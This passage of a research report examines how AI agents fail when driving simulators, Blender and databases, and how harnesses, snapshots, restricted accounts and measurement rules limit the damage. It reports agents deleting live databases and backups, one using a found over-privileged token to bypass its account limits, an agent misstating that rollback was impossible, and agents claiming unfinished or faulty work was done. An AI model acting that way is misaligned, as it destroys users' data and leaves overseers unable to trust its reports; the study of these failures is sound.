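The rules are looser for decks that the model wrote itself, because it may return a revised version of the whole deck. The harness rejects a revision that drops a solver type, an initial-condition type, a required main section or all the wells. Individual events aren't on that list, so a revision could presumably still drop one, and the harness would have to detect afterwards that nothing had run.

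To test local repair, Taverniers and colleagues took two working decks and introduced three defects, one at a time. They broke a reference to a well's controls, removed a table of fluid properties whose values were in the request, and gave the wrong name for a solver. Each defect stopped GEOS. With repair switched on, one edit fixed each defect, and repair left the working decks unchanged. After the solver repair, the pressures, stresses and displacements matched the original simulation in all 495 comparisons. But they chose defects that their harness already had a way to repair. The experiment shows that a local edit can fix a fault without damaging anything else, but not how often such edits would fix unfamiliar faults.

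### Eighty attempts at two simulations

A separate experiment, with repair switched off, tested what the agent needs in order to write a good deck in the first place. In one problem, carbon dioxide already in the rock rises towards the layer that seals it in. In the other, one well injects carbon dioxide while another draws fluid out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each problem ten times under four conditions, which makes 80 attempts. A simulation counted as accepted if it finished, passed the physical checks and matched the request:

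| What the agent had | Structurally valid decks | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 5/20 | 0/20 |
| Documentation, example decks and instructions | 20/20 | 0/20 |
| The same, with rules that correct the structure | 20/20 | 0/20 |
| The same, with rules that also calculate physical values | 20/20 | 20/20 |

Documentation made every deck valid, but all the simulations were still wrong. Even with the structural corrections, all ten attempts at the first problem had the wrong initial pressure and temperature. In nine of the ten attempts at the second, the pressures in the wells didn't have the requested relation to the pressure in the rock. These values depend on one another. For example, the pressure at a given depth depends on the weight of the brine above it, and therefore on the brine's density. The language model previously had to supply such values, but the final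 set of rules calculated them from the fluid model.

The agent needed both kinds of rule, even though the structural corrections left the acceptance rate in the table at zero. When Taverniers and colleagues took 20 saved decks and supplied the calculated values, 9 led to accepted simulations without the structural corrections and all 20 did with them.

Rules like these cover only the cases that somebody foresaw. Taverniers and colleagues largely accept this objection. They developed the rules on the same two problems they used for the test, so the result of 20 out of 20 doesn't estimate success on a new problem. They say that new physics would need new rules and checks, and propose a test on problems that the developers don't see until the rules are final.

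Their method carried over to a second simulator, OpenFOAM, but only after they wrote rules for it. Adding rules to written guidance raised the share of cases that passed from 10% to 50% on one version of a simulated dam break and from 10% to 60% on another.

Another reply is that a harness can stop when its rules don't apply. For instance, the version of GEOS in the study can't combine a rock fault generated at run time with a certain kind of well, and the simulation aborts before the first time step. The plan has to change so that the fault is built into the simulation grid beforehand or the well is replaced with a simpler source of fluid. When a test request ruled out both alternatives, the harness passed it to a person before writing a deck. It could do so only because the developers already knew about the conflict. If a request leaves something unspecified and neither the language model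 nor a rule catches this, the choice that fills the gap may go unnoticed.

Taverniers and colleagues also tried using a language model to catch errors the rules missed. It read 12 decks that contradicted the request in ways no rule checked for, and the correct version of each. It found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the correct decks and sent the other 11 to a person. The researchers left this check out of the main system.

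### When a script stops halfway

GEOS can start again from its deck after a failed run, but a live Blender session keeps the failed script's changes. Suppose an agent runs this script to add two stools to a room and raise a lamp:

```python
import bpy

for x in (-0.6, 0.6):
    bpy.ops.mesh.primitive_cube_add(size=0.4, location=(x, 0, 0.2))
    bpy.context.object.name = "Stool"

bpy.data.objects["Lamp"].location.z = 1.2
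```

The lamp's name is "Desk lamp", so the last line raises a `KeyError`. By then, Blender has added both stools and named them "Stool" and "Stool.001", because two objects can't share a name. Only the lamp appears in the traceback. The agent corrects the name and runs the whole script again, this time without an error.

The agent edited the line correctly but also reran the lines that had already worked, so the room now contains four stools instead of two. The new stools occupy exactly the same space as the old ones, so a picture may look right, but a list of objects also contains "Stool.002" and "Stool.003". If the user later asks for the left stool to go by the window, the agent may move one copy and leave the other behind.

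The agent could have run only the last line, but it would have had to know exactly where the script stopped. A safer remedy is to write an *idempotent* script, one that gives the same result however often it runs:

```python
import bpy

def place_stool(name, x):
    stool = bpy.data.objects.get(name)
    if stool is None:
        bpy.ops.mesh.primitive_cube_add(size=0.4)
        stool = bpy.context.object
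        stool.name = name
    stool.location = (x, 0, 0.2)

place_stool("Stool left", -0.6)
place_stool("Stool right", 0.6)
bpy.data.objects["Desk lamp"].location.z = 1.2
```

The function looks for a stool with the right name and adds one only if it finds none. It then sets the stool's position in either case. The script also gives positions as fixed values rather than changes. The earlier correction to the floating lamp instead subtracted 0.05 from its height, so running it twice would push the lamp's base right through the 4-centimetre tabletop.

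Relying on names can still cause errors. If the user had already made an object called "Stool left", the script would treat it as one it had created and move it. The script could also stop after adding a cube but before naming it, and the next run would add another.

Gao and Juluri put similar rules in their prompts. The agent must reuse names, modify existing objects instead of recreating them, and never clear the scene or delete anything. To remove an object from view, it adds 1,000 to the object's x-coordinate, which a person can reverse. If the script can't find an object it is meant to modify, it should do nothing. That prevents duplicates, but a misspelt name then produces no error and no change. The model can also break these rules, since they are only part of a prompt.

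An agent can also lose track of objects it has created. *Control Blender 3D using Gemini/LLMs via Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that Gemini could make a cylinder but, when asked to make it taller, replied that it couldn't adjust existing objects. The developer blamed lost references between turns and had Gemini write one long script for each request, which keeps the references in variables. This worked well for new scenes but didn't fully solve modifying old ones. A long script can also leave more work unfinished when it crashes.

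### Snapshots, undo and working on a copy

The harness can instead put the document back as it was before the failed script. In Blender, one line saves a *snapshot* without changing which file is open:

```python
bpy.ops.wm.save_as_mainfile(filepath="/tmp/before.blend", copy=True)
```

If the next script fails, the harness reopens the snapshot and the agent runs the corrected script from the start. Reopening the snapshot discards anything the user has changed by hand since it was taken. The application's undo command is quicker, but it may take several steps to reverse one script, and it restores only the document. If the script overwrote an image file on disk, undo won't bring back the old image.

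Databases offer a stricter form of undo, the *transaction*, which is a group of changes that the program can cancel together. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, began a transaction in four database programs, deleted a table of orders and cancelled the transaction. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB didn't, because they make earlier changes permanent before they delete a table. An agent therefore can't assume that cancelling a transaction undoes every change in it.

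Working on a copy protects the original if the copy is complete and the original stays where it is. One reported loss involved files in iCloud, Apple's online storage, which can leave a small placeholder on the computer instead of the file itself. An agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the situation with invented data. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.6-sol each repeated the mistake in all three runs, although neither lost anything when the files themselves were on the computer. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided the mistake.

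### Commands that deleted data

The best-documented losses come from agents that managed software and servers, not 3D scenes, but the errors behind them are familiar, and a Blender script can delete files too. In February 2026, a coding agent deleted the system behind DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses, when it was supposed to remove some accidental duplicates. The site's owner, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

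Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes online infrastructure and keeps a list of it in a *state file*. He had moved to a new computer without that file. When Claude Code ran `terraform apply`, Terraform had no record of the existing system and started to build it again. Grigorev saw a suspiciously long list of new resources and stopped the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

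The agent began removing them with individual commands. While it did so, Grigorev copied over an archive from his old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with an old one that listed the real system. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it continue.

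The command completed successfully, deleting the servers, the database with two and a half years of coursework, and the automatic snapshots. One table in the database had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev discovered the loss when he opened the site. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, a user named Anuraag Gupta reported that in July 2025 Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder but carried on as if the folder existed. It then tried to move his files there one by one. When the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can instead rename each file to the same name, so that each overwrites the last. Only one of Gupta's files survived, and attempts to reverse the moves failed. Checking for the folder before the first move would have prevented the loss.

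Days earlier, an agent on the programming platform Replit had deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, even though he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. It then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* reports that he tried one and it worked. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly concludes from the Replit and Gemini cases that developers have to plan for recovery, because both agents broke something they couldn't fix.

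Wang and colleagues tested a possible cause of the Replit deletion. They gave agents a bug to fix in a small application during a ban on changes. The application's tests used the live database, so agents that ran them to check their work erased 1,206 records. Current models erased the records in about half of the runs, and in none of the 15 runs where the tests had a separate database. The Replit agent may have run something else, but the experiment shows that an agent can cause this kind of loss through an ordinary step, without being reckless.

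Better feedback prevented some of the damage. Models caused harm in 85% to 98% of runs of the rebuilt incidents they repeated most often. Restating the rule in the user's message lowered this only to between 67% and 80%. Adding a note after each command's output worked better, though somebody has to know about the danger to write it. The note named the danger and its consequence, such as that the tests erase the live database, and lowered the rate to 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other four models.

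These cases can't show how often agents destroy data, because people report only some losses. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records, distinguishes real losses from attacks that researchers demonstrated. Wang and colleagues found 72 reports of real harm in their own collection. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, and 62 of the 72 incidents involved no attacker.

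### What sandboxes, approval prompts and backups cost

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, in which an agent can run commands without reaching anything outside. It would keep a faulty Blender script away from the user's other files. It won't protect a document inside it, so the agent should receive a copy. Someone also has to supply the textures, add-ons and licences the work needs, and copy the results out. If the user shares folders or passwords with the sandbox to save this effort, the agent can damage or misuse them.

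Ordinary file permissions give weaker protection. Docker, a company that sells isolation software, describes a case from October 2025 in which Claude Code tried to delete everything on a computer, starting from the top-level folder. The system blocked thousands of deletions because the files belonged to other accounts. These permissions protect the operating system but not usually the user's own documents, which normally belong to the account the agent runs under.

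An *approval prompt* makes the agent wait until a person allows a command. Wang and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who approved only what the task required. Each of the five models ran 27 times, and none caused harm. But GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of its 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without any safeguard. The two sets of tasks differed, so it is uncertain how much the prompt reduced completion. Unlike the simulated user, a real user gets tired and may not understand a command. Grigorev saw the agent's message about `terraform destroy` and found it reasonable, so a prompt might not have saved his database.

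Builders can also give the agent a restricted account. Kaya and colleagues tested accounts that could change data but not delete whole tables, using four small open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. On PostgreSQL, the agents permanently destroyed original records in 21 of 432 runs with full rights and in 21 of 432 with restricted rights. Many of these losses came from deleting or changing individual rows, which the restricted account allowed. Sometimes an agent that couldn't empty a table deleted its rows instead. On Valkey, the restricted account blocked the commands behind nearly all the losses, and the number of runs with losses fell from 48 to none. Restricted accounts lowered success on ordinary tasks by at most 9 points where the effect could be measured, but they also block legitimate changes to a table's structure.

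An agent can also get around the limits of its own account. Kaya and colleagues describe a case from April 2026 in which a coding agent at the company PocketOS ran into a password problem while working on a test system. It found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups and later added a delay before deletions take effect.

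Backups were the most dependable protection in the experiments. Cassandra, a database program, takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. It lost protected records in 62 of 432 runs with full rights, and Kaya and colleagues recovered them every time, though they did so within seconds, before anyone had added new data that a restoration might lose. A backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. Across all nine database programs, in 215 of the 392 runs with permanent losses, the agent destroyed only a backup copy, mostly because the task was to remove every table not on a list and the backup wasn't on it.

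Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control. Every night, an automatic process restores one to a new database and checks that it can read the data. He also reviews each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself, so he loses much of the convenience of using an agent.

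## Visible failures: scripts that crash, stall or deliver nothing

A *visible failure* is a run that crashes, stalls or ends without the requested result, so anyone who looks can see that it failed. The term applies to the whole run, which can still succeed if a script crashes and the agent repairs it.

An agent can report success and still fail visibly. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate scientific software, describes a run in which MiniMax-M3 had to mark a sound recording in Praat, a speech-analysis program. The agent opened a code editor by mistake, described saving its work in Praat and reported that the task was complete, but a look in the folder would have shown that there was no file. In 84 other runs, the agents left only a placeholder, such as a table with a header and no rows. A check that the file exists would pass, but anyone who opened it would see that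 it was empty.

### Commands from another version

This line selects EEVEE, Blender's fast renderer:

```python
bpy.context.scene.render.engine = "BLENDER_EEVEE"
```

A script that sets Blender's render engine to `BLENDER_EEVEE` works up to Blender 4.1 and again from 5.0, but it crashes in the versions between, where the engine is named `BLENDER_EEVEE_NEXT`. Atomic Object's *What Happened When I Tried Blender Scripting with AI* describes an agent whose script for a simple house stopped on this error. The developer hadn't told the agent which version of Blender was installed. Telling it the version led to fewer errors but didn't eliminate them.

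Models make this mistake because they learned from code for many versions at once. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models without tools on different releases of the same libraries. Most models were less accurate on newer releases for commands that had changed, while accuracy hardly varied for stable commands. Most wrong names were real names from the same library, and some wrong arguments would have been right in another version.

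Other programs have the same problem. In one OpenFOAM task, GPT-5.6 Sol gave two input files the names used by a different distribution of the program. Short test runs exposed the mistake, and the agent corrected it within a few steps.

Early measurements found that models wrote many outdated commands. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites a study in which 37.4% of GPT-3.5's library calls were *deprecated*, meaning the library's developers had marked them for replacement. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. It also warns that models don't always follow the correct documentation when given it.

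Deprecated commands often still work, so counting crashes misses some uses of them. In *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), the best customised model solved 26.8% of one set of tasks when only current commands were accepted, and 31.7% when deprecated ones were accepted too. The additional scripts accepted under the looser rule run today but may crash after an upgrade. *ManiBench* (2026), a test of scripts for the animation library Manim, therefore fails any script that imports something deprecated, even if the script runs.

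*3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models write scripts for objects such as crabs and dragonflies in Blender 5.0, and traced most failures to mismatches between the scripts and Blender's scripting interface. It excluded two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Nano, because fewer than 10% of their scripts ran at the first attempt.

In 2025, models also made more basic mistakes. The supplement to *BlenderGym*, a benchmark of scene editing from that year, includes these two lines, slightly tidied here:

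```python
key_blocks['Ball Size'].value =
color_ramp.color_ramp.elements[0].color = [1.0, 1.0, 1.0]
```

Phi-3.5 wrote the first line and left out the value, so Python can't parse it. GPT-4o wrote the second, which gives red, green and blue but omits the fourth number Blender requires, which sets opacity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed replacing a line that wasn't in the script.

*CodeGen-3D* (Ji, Aditya and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Blender scripts written for 100 descriptions of objects failed to run. The failure rate was between 21% and 92% for eight general-purpose models, but 3% to 4% for a model specialised in Blender and for an agent that corrected its own scripts. The agent's rate is low partly because it gets extra attempts. Like the error rate in the LLMR experiment, this failure rate counts only crashes.

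### Commands that depend on hidden context

Many Blender commands act on the *active object*, usually the one the user clicked last. A new scene normally contains a cube, which is active. This script deletes it and then tries to switch to editing mode:

```python
import bpy

bpy.data.objects.remove(bpy.data.objects["Cube"])
bpy.ops.object.mode_set(mode='EDIT')
```

Blender raises a `RuntimeError` at the last line because there is nothing to edit. The command exists and is spelled correctly, so looking it up in the documentation may not help. The script should first choose an object, as Atomic Object does with `bpy.context.view_layer.objects.active = front_wall`.

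Models probably make this error because the active object doesn't appear in the code. Someone who pastes an example from a tutorial has often just clicked the right object, but a model that copies the example can't rely on that. If the wrong object is active, Blender may change it without reporting an error.

### Wrong paths and missing files

A script can do all the work and still leave the result where nobody looks for it:

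```python
bpy.context.scene.render.filepath = "renders/vase.png"
bpy.ops.render.render(write_still=True)
```

Blender reads a path that begins with `//` as relative to the folder containing the scene file. This path has no `//`, so Blender normally reads it as relative to the folder from which the harness launched Blender. If the harness then looks for the picture beside the scene file, it won't find one. A model that hasn't been given the location of either folder has to guess which path to use.

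A wrong guess can use up an entire run. In one *OSWorld-Science* task, the agent had to install an extension for QuPath, a program for studying microscope images. Claude Opus 5 downloaded the right file but copied it to a guessed folder that QuPath didn't check. At step 19 it opened the menu where the extension should have appeared and found only the standard entries. It restarted the program nine times in all, and the menu was still the same at step 98. GPT-6 Astra dropped the file onto QuPath's window, which opened a prompt for the install location, and finished the task in 31 steps.

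Agents can fail even at writing a short report. In at least 15 runs with the simulation program Ansys Fluent, the agent had the correct values, but its first attempt to save them produced no file, an empty file or invalid JSON. Nine of those runs recovered after the agent inspected the file. Another succeeded after about thirty attempts without inspecting it, and five never produced a valid report.

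### Time and memory limits

Two lines of Blender code can demand more memory than a computer has:

```python
mod = bpy.data.objects["Statue"].modifiers.new("Smooth", "SUBSURF")
mod.levels = 6
```

Blender's Subdivision Surface modifier smooths a surface by dividing each four-sided face into four, and `levels` sets how many times it does so. If a statue starts with 20,000 such faces and `levels` is 6, it ends up with 20,000 × 4⁶, or about 82 million. The operating system may shut Blender down before it can print a traceback. This growth is easy to miss because the same setting on a cube produces only 24,576 faces.

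Long calculations can also exceed a time or step limit. Claude Opus 5 correctly set up an OpenFOAM simulation of air flowing over a bump and wrote a file that would have split the work among four processor cores, but it never used the file. The simulation ran on one core while the agent spent 85 of its 100 steps waiting. The simulation finished 26 seconds before the run ended, too late for the agent to export the result.

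### Ninety-one failed flow simulations

OpenFOAM simulates fluids by dividing space into a *mesh* of small cells. Each of the 14 OpenFOAM tasks in *OSWorld-Science* came with a coarse and a fine mesh, and the agent had to solve the same flow on both. Twelve models tried each task once, with up to 100 steps and three hours. The agents received screenshots, but they operated OpenFOAM mostly by typing commands into a terminal. Of 168 runs, 77 succeeded and 91 failed:

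| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent's input never reached the simulation | 5 |
| The agent gave up before solving both meshes | 4 |
| The agent never started the solver on at least one mesh | 14 |
| The solver stopped before its first iteration on at least one mesh | 26 |
| The agent solved a different problem | 24 |
| The calculation was unfinished | 7 |
| The agent failed to export a finished result | 5 |
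| The export damaged the values | 6 |

The first four rows cover 49 runs, more than half of the failures. Missing entries in the input files often caused the start-up errors. In three of the five runs in the first row, a Python syntax error stopped the agent's code before it typed anything. The harness returned only a screenshot, so the agent never saw the error. The same kind of error occurred in five successful runs, but in those the agent sent the input again within a step or two.

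In the 14 runs where the agent never started the solver, the main problem was that it kept reading files. Claude Sonnet 5 had a nearly correct simulation of a heated cavity by step 41, then spent the remaining 59 steps listing and re-reading its own files. In three runs, Kimi K3 spent between 69 and 86 steps reading OpenFOAM's installed files. Successful runs typically had a solver running by step 7. Starting the solver early is useful because a start-up error shows what is missing from the input files, while more reading may not.

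The agents may have re-read files because the harness showed most models only their last five exchanges, which might not include an earlier check of the same file. A test with Claude Opus 5 on 23 QuPath tasks fits this explanation. When the harness kept ten screenshots instead of one, the average run length fell from 52 steps to 22 and the score rose from 35.2% to 57.0%. But each task had only one run per setting, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The score was lower with 15 screenshots than with ten.

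Agents can also stop too soon. Many harnesses end a run when the model replies without an action, so a model can end the run by writing a plan and waiting for approval. In four mapping runs, the agent stopped because its replies contained no executable action. Stopping is sensible when a permission or licence is missing, but the four OpenFOAM runs in the table ended before reaching their step limit.

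Five weaker models (MiniMax-M3, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen-CUA, Qwen3.7-Plus and Claude Sonnet 5) accounted for 40 of the 49 early failures. Four strong models (Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) had none. All eight of their failures came after the solver was running on both meshes. In three, a setting was wrong; in two, digits were lost during export; and in three, the work was unfinished.

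Of the 24 runs that solved a different problem, 20 used a setting that contradicted the task and four substituted a formula or the agent's own code for the required simulation. Kimi K3, for instance, chose the calculation method `linearUpwindV`, which the instructions explicitly ruled out. It displayed the file six times in its last 24 steps without questioning that line. When the researchers changed that one word and reran the simulation, it received full marks. Of the 20 simulations with wrong settings, five became unstable and 15 settled on a different solution, which makes many of these failures silent.

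### From a started simulation to an answer

Kumar, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *MDGYM*, found a similar loss between starting a simulation and finishing it. Their 169 problems use LAMMPS and GROMACS, two programs that calculate how atoms move. The table shows the share of all runs on easy problems that reached each stage:

| Agent and model | Started a simulation | Gave an answer | Fully correct |
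|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 33% | 21% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 98% | 37% | 21% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 23% | 58% | 2% |
| OpenHands, gpt-oss-20B | 47% | 16% | 0% |

For Claude Code and Codex, this amounts to about four answers for every ten simulations started. The ratio was about the same on easy and hard problems, but roughly six in ten answers to easy problems were fully correct, compared with one in six answers to hard ones.

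The agents failed in different ways. Syntax errors made up 37% of the errors in Claude Code's failed runs and 50% in Codex's. Giving up early accounted for 82% of gpt-oss-20B's errors. Qwen3-Coder gave more answers than it ran simulations, and 46% of its errors were invented answers. Invented answers aren't visible failures, because the user still receives a number.

Some crashes came from mistakes in setting up the physical system rather than from misspellings. GROMACS reads the positions of the atoms from one file and their types and bonds from another. If an agent adds water to the first file but not the second, the two no longer match and GROMACS will not start. Such mismatches were the largest category of GROMACS errors, at 29.0%. In LAMMPS, 13.6% of errors were "lost atoms", which can occur when two atoms start too close together and the force between them throws them out of the simulated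 space.

The time limit also affected the results. Each run had 300 seconds plus three times the length of the reference simulation, so an agent had 35 minutes in total if the reference simulation took 10. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may penalise agents that think longer before acting. The tests took place in April and May 2026, and newer models might get further in the same time.

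### Free code against a fixed workflow

A harness can prevent many of these crashes by not letting the model write code. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, tested this on the design of tiny optical devices, such as patterned surfaces that filter or steer light. In a *fixed workflow*, the model filled in a structured description of the device and an ordinary program simulated it. A *structured agent* could plan its own steps and use files, but had to run simulations through the same kind of description. A *free-coding agent* wrote its own simulation code. Five models attempted 52 tasks with each arrangement:

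| Main cause of failure | Fixed workflow | Structured agent | Free-coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, tool or API error | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Wrong path or faulty file | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| Timeout or incomplete evaluation | 29 | 34 | 33 |
| Simulator error | 34 | 16 | 13 |
| Missing or invalid result | 4 | 38 | 13 |
| Wrong setup | 9 | 25 | 0 |
| Design missed its target | 24 | 19 | 6 |
| All failures, out of 260 runs | 100 | 133 | 115 |

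Code and API errors caused a quarter of the free-coding agent's 115 failures but none of those in the structured arrangements. Each failure has only one label, and a design whose code crashed never got far enough to miss its target, so the low number of missed targets in the last column doesn't prove that the agent's designs were better.

The best arrangement depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, free coding averaged 79.8% success across the three types of task, the highest figure in the experiment, compared with 69.1% for the fixed workflow. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, free coding averaged only 33.8%, compared with 60.5% for the fixed workflow. A strong model can apparently gain more from coding freely than it loses to crashes. But Claude also used more tokens with free coding, about 1.37 million per run compared with 314,000 for the fixed workflow.

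Each model attempted each task only once per arrangement. It also wrote the program that evaluated its own designs, so the success rates are less certain than the crash counts.

### What visible failures cost

A single crashed script is largely harmless, because nobody mistakes it for success and the agent can usually read the error and try again. The repairs still take time, however. In *VibePrevisBench*, the test of Blender animations, weaker agents needed more rounds to deal with failed calls to the scripting interface.

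Across all the software in *OSWorld-Science*, 667 runs ended without an answer, while 400 delivered a wrong one. Of the 667, 613 ran out of steps or time. A fully successful run took a median of 19 steps, about a fifth of the usual limit of 100. The benchmark was partly responsible for some of these failures, because its instructions called for a chemical drawing program that wasn't installed, although agents could have written the required file without it.

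In one statistics task, Kimi K3 uploaded the data to an online program, wrote the analysis and had correct results on the screen by step 82. It ran out of budget three steps later without having saved anything. The run lasted 73 minutes and used 11.64 million input tokens. GPT-6 Astra switched to a program on the local computer and completed the same task in 2.8 minutes.

Cost depends on the model as well as on how often it fails. Kimi K3 scored 30.2%, including partial credit, at an average cost of $11.70 per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73.7% at $6.50. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 22.6%, but it cost $0.23 per task, so a user could afford many more attempts.

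A user who is watching can stop a stalled run early, but one who leaves the agent working overnight may find no drawings in the morning, or a live document with half the changes made. A harness can reduce this harm by checking for the expected file and trying again if it is missing or empty. That check won't catch a complete file with the wrong contents.

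## Silent failures: scripts that run and give the wrong result

A *silent failure* is a run in which the agent claims that the task is finished and delivers a valid result, such as a part that opens and renders normally, but the result fails at least one of the task's requirements. The earlier steel plate, whose hole stopped partway through, would be a silent failure if the agent reported it as done.

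The failure would have been visible if the script had crashed and left no plate. The agent could also have delivered the same plate and said that the hole doesn't go all the way through. That would have been an honest report of partial work, and the user would have known the plate was wrong.

A larger mistake can be easier to notice. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a simulation of moving atoms that should advance in steps of 2 femtoseconds. Steps of 1 femtosecond only make it slower, and steps of 10 crash it at once, but steps of 3 let it finish with corrupted results.

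A silent failure can happen without deception. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work to the main project and reported "Done". The request concerned a contributor's separate copy. Every step succeeded, and the agent may simply have missed the difference between the copy and the main project.

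Training could also produce false claims without any intent to deceive. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that leading agents commonly oversell unfinished work, and hypothesizes that training rewards the appearance of completion. Under this hypothesis, agents do easy tasks and report them done, so training doesn't need to reward the work separately from the report. Tedious tasks take more effort to do but not to report as done, so agents may claim to have finished work they haven't.

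### Measuring a part before calling it done

The most direct measurements of silent failure come from CAD. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) wrote 13 tasks, including a washer, a stepped shaft, an L-shaped bracket and two edits to existing designs. A program, their oracle, measured each finished part and applied 122 checks of properties such as dimensions, volume and hole positions. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each attempted every task three times under each of three arrangements, for 156 attempts per arrangement.

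In the first arrangement, the model wrote one script and received no results from running it. In the second, the harness ran each script and returned the part's measurements, including the radius, position and length of every cylindrical surface. It didn't return the target values or whether the part was correct. If the model wrote "DONE" next to a new script, the harness did not accept this until the model had received that version's measurements. In the third, one model acted as planner, coder and checker, and as checker it used the measurements to decide whether the part was finished.

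| | One script | Measurement before claim | Planner, coder and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parts | 64.1% | 77.6% | 61.5% |
| Completion claims | 153 | 126 | 89 |
| Claim precision | 64.1% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |

Claim precision is the share of completion claims that are true. With one script, 55 of the 153 claims were false. Of these, 22 were silent failures and the other 33 were about scripts that produced no valid part. A harness that ran each script and rejected claims about invalid parts would have raised precision from 64% to about 82% without any measurements. The rest of the rise to 96% came from the drop in silent failures.

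That drop is unlikely to be due to chance. When Rodrigues and colleagues paired attempts by task, model and repetition, the second arrangement removed 18 silent failures and introduced one. It also had fewer silent failures in each of the three repetitions.

### Feedback or the rule about claims

The second arrangement made two changes at once. It gave the agent measurements, and it made the agent see them before a claim could count. To separate these, Rodrigues and colleagues ran an ablation with the same measurements but an older rule, under which a claim could end the run even if it came with a script that hadn't yet run:

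| | Older rule | Measurement before claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct parts | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| Claim precision | 67.6% | 96.0% |
| Silent failures | 14 of 156 | 5 of 156 |

They conclude that the rule, rather than the feedback, made the difference. For silent failures alone, the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The p-value is 0.056, so if the rule had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 18 experiments. The test also treats the attempts as independent, although attempts at the same task tend to fail together. Silent failures fell with three of the models but rose from none to two with Qwen. For two models, the runs under the older rule also came three months after the runs under the new one.

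The difference in precision is far too large to be chance. But it probably comes mostly from claims about scripts that produced no valid part, because there were too few silent failures to account for most of the false claims.

The ablation also doesn't show that feedback is unimportant, because it compares offering feedback with requiring the agent to receive it. Under the older rule, an agent could finish before receiving any measurements of its final part. The stricter rule still depends on those measurements being available. The result supports requiring them before an agent can finish, and this rule is simple to add to a harness. The second arrangement used about 2,800 input tokens per attempt, compared with about 200 for a single script.

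An agent can see a measurement and still fail to act on it. In one of the five remaining silent failures, DeepSeek V3.2 made a flanged bushing, a sleeve with a rim at one end. Its 20-millimetre bore had to run the full 30 millimetres but stopped after 15. The harness reported the bore's length. In its last message, the agent noted that the bore was half as long as required, but still ended with "DONE" and a confidence of 0.60.

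The rule allowed this because it only required the agent to see the numbers. A person who read the whole message would learn about the fault, but a program that looked only for the word "DONE" would pass the part on. *OSWorld-Science* describes a similar lapse in OpenFOAM, where an agent solved the flow correctly and ran several checks on its output but never compared the results with the required tolerance.

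### The checker's caution and the agents' confidence

The planner, coder and checker matched the second arrangement's precision but produced fewer correct parts with a completion claim, 85 compared with 121. The checker held back three faulty parts, but it also held back 11 correct ones. Of the 60 failed attempts, 53 produced no valid part. Rodrigues and colleagues link these crashes to the coder receiving the checker's comments instead of the measurements. On these tasks, the extra roles brought no advantage over one agent that had to read its own measurements.

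The agents also stated how confident they were that each part met every requirement. With one script, their average confidence was 0.97, but only 64% of the parts were correct. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success, called the *calibration error*, was 0.32. It fell to 0.09 when agents had to see measurements first.

AUROC is the usual measure of whether lower confidence indicates a worse part. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct part has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With measurements, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.65 to 0.83 for DeepSeek. It fell from 0.65 to 0.50 for Qwen, because Qwen gave a confidence of 1.0 whether the part was right or wrong. It could not be calculated for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the second arrangement, because that model made no faulty parts. Across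 all three arrangements, silent failures had an average confidence of 0.93, so a rule that accepted only parts above 0.9 would probably have let many of them through.

### How far the rates can be trusted

Thirteen tasks are enough to compare arrangements but too few to predict how often an agent will fail silently elsewhere. Even for the mix of tasks in the experiment, the 95% confidence interval around the 14.1% rate runs from 5.8% to 24.4%. Of the 31 silent failures across the three arrangements, 19 occurred on two tasks, the L-shaped bracket and a plate with stepped holes.

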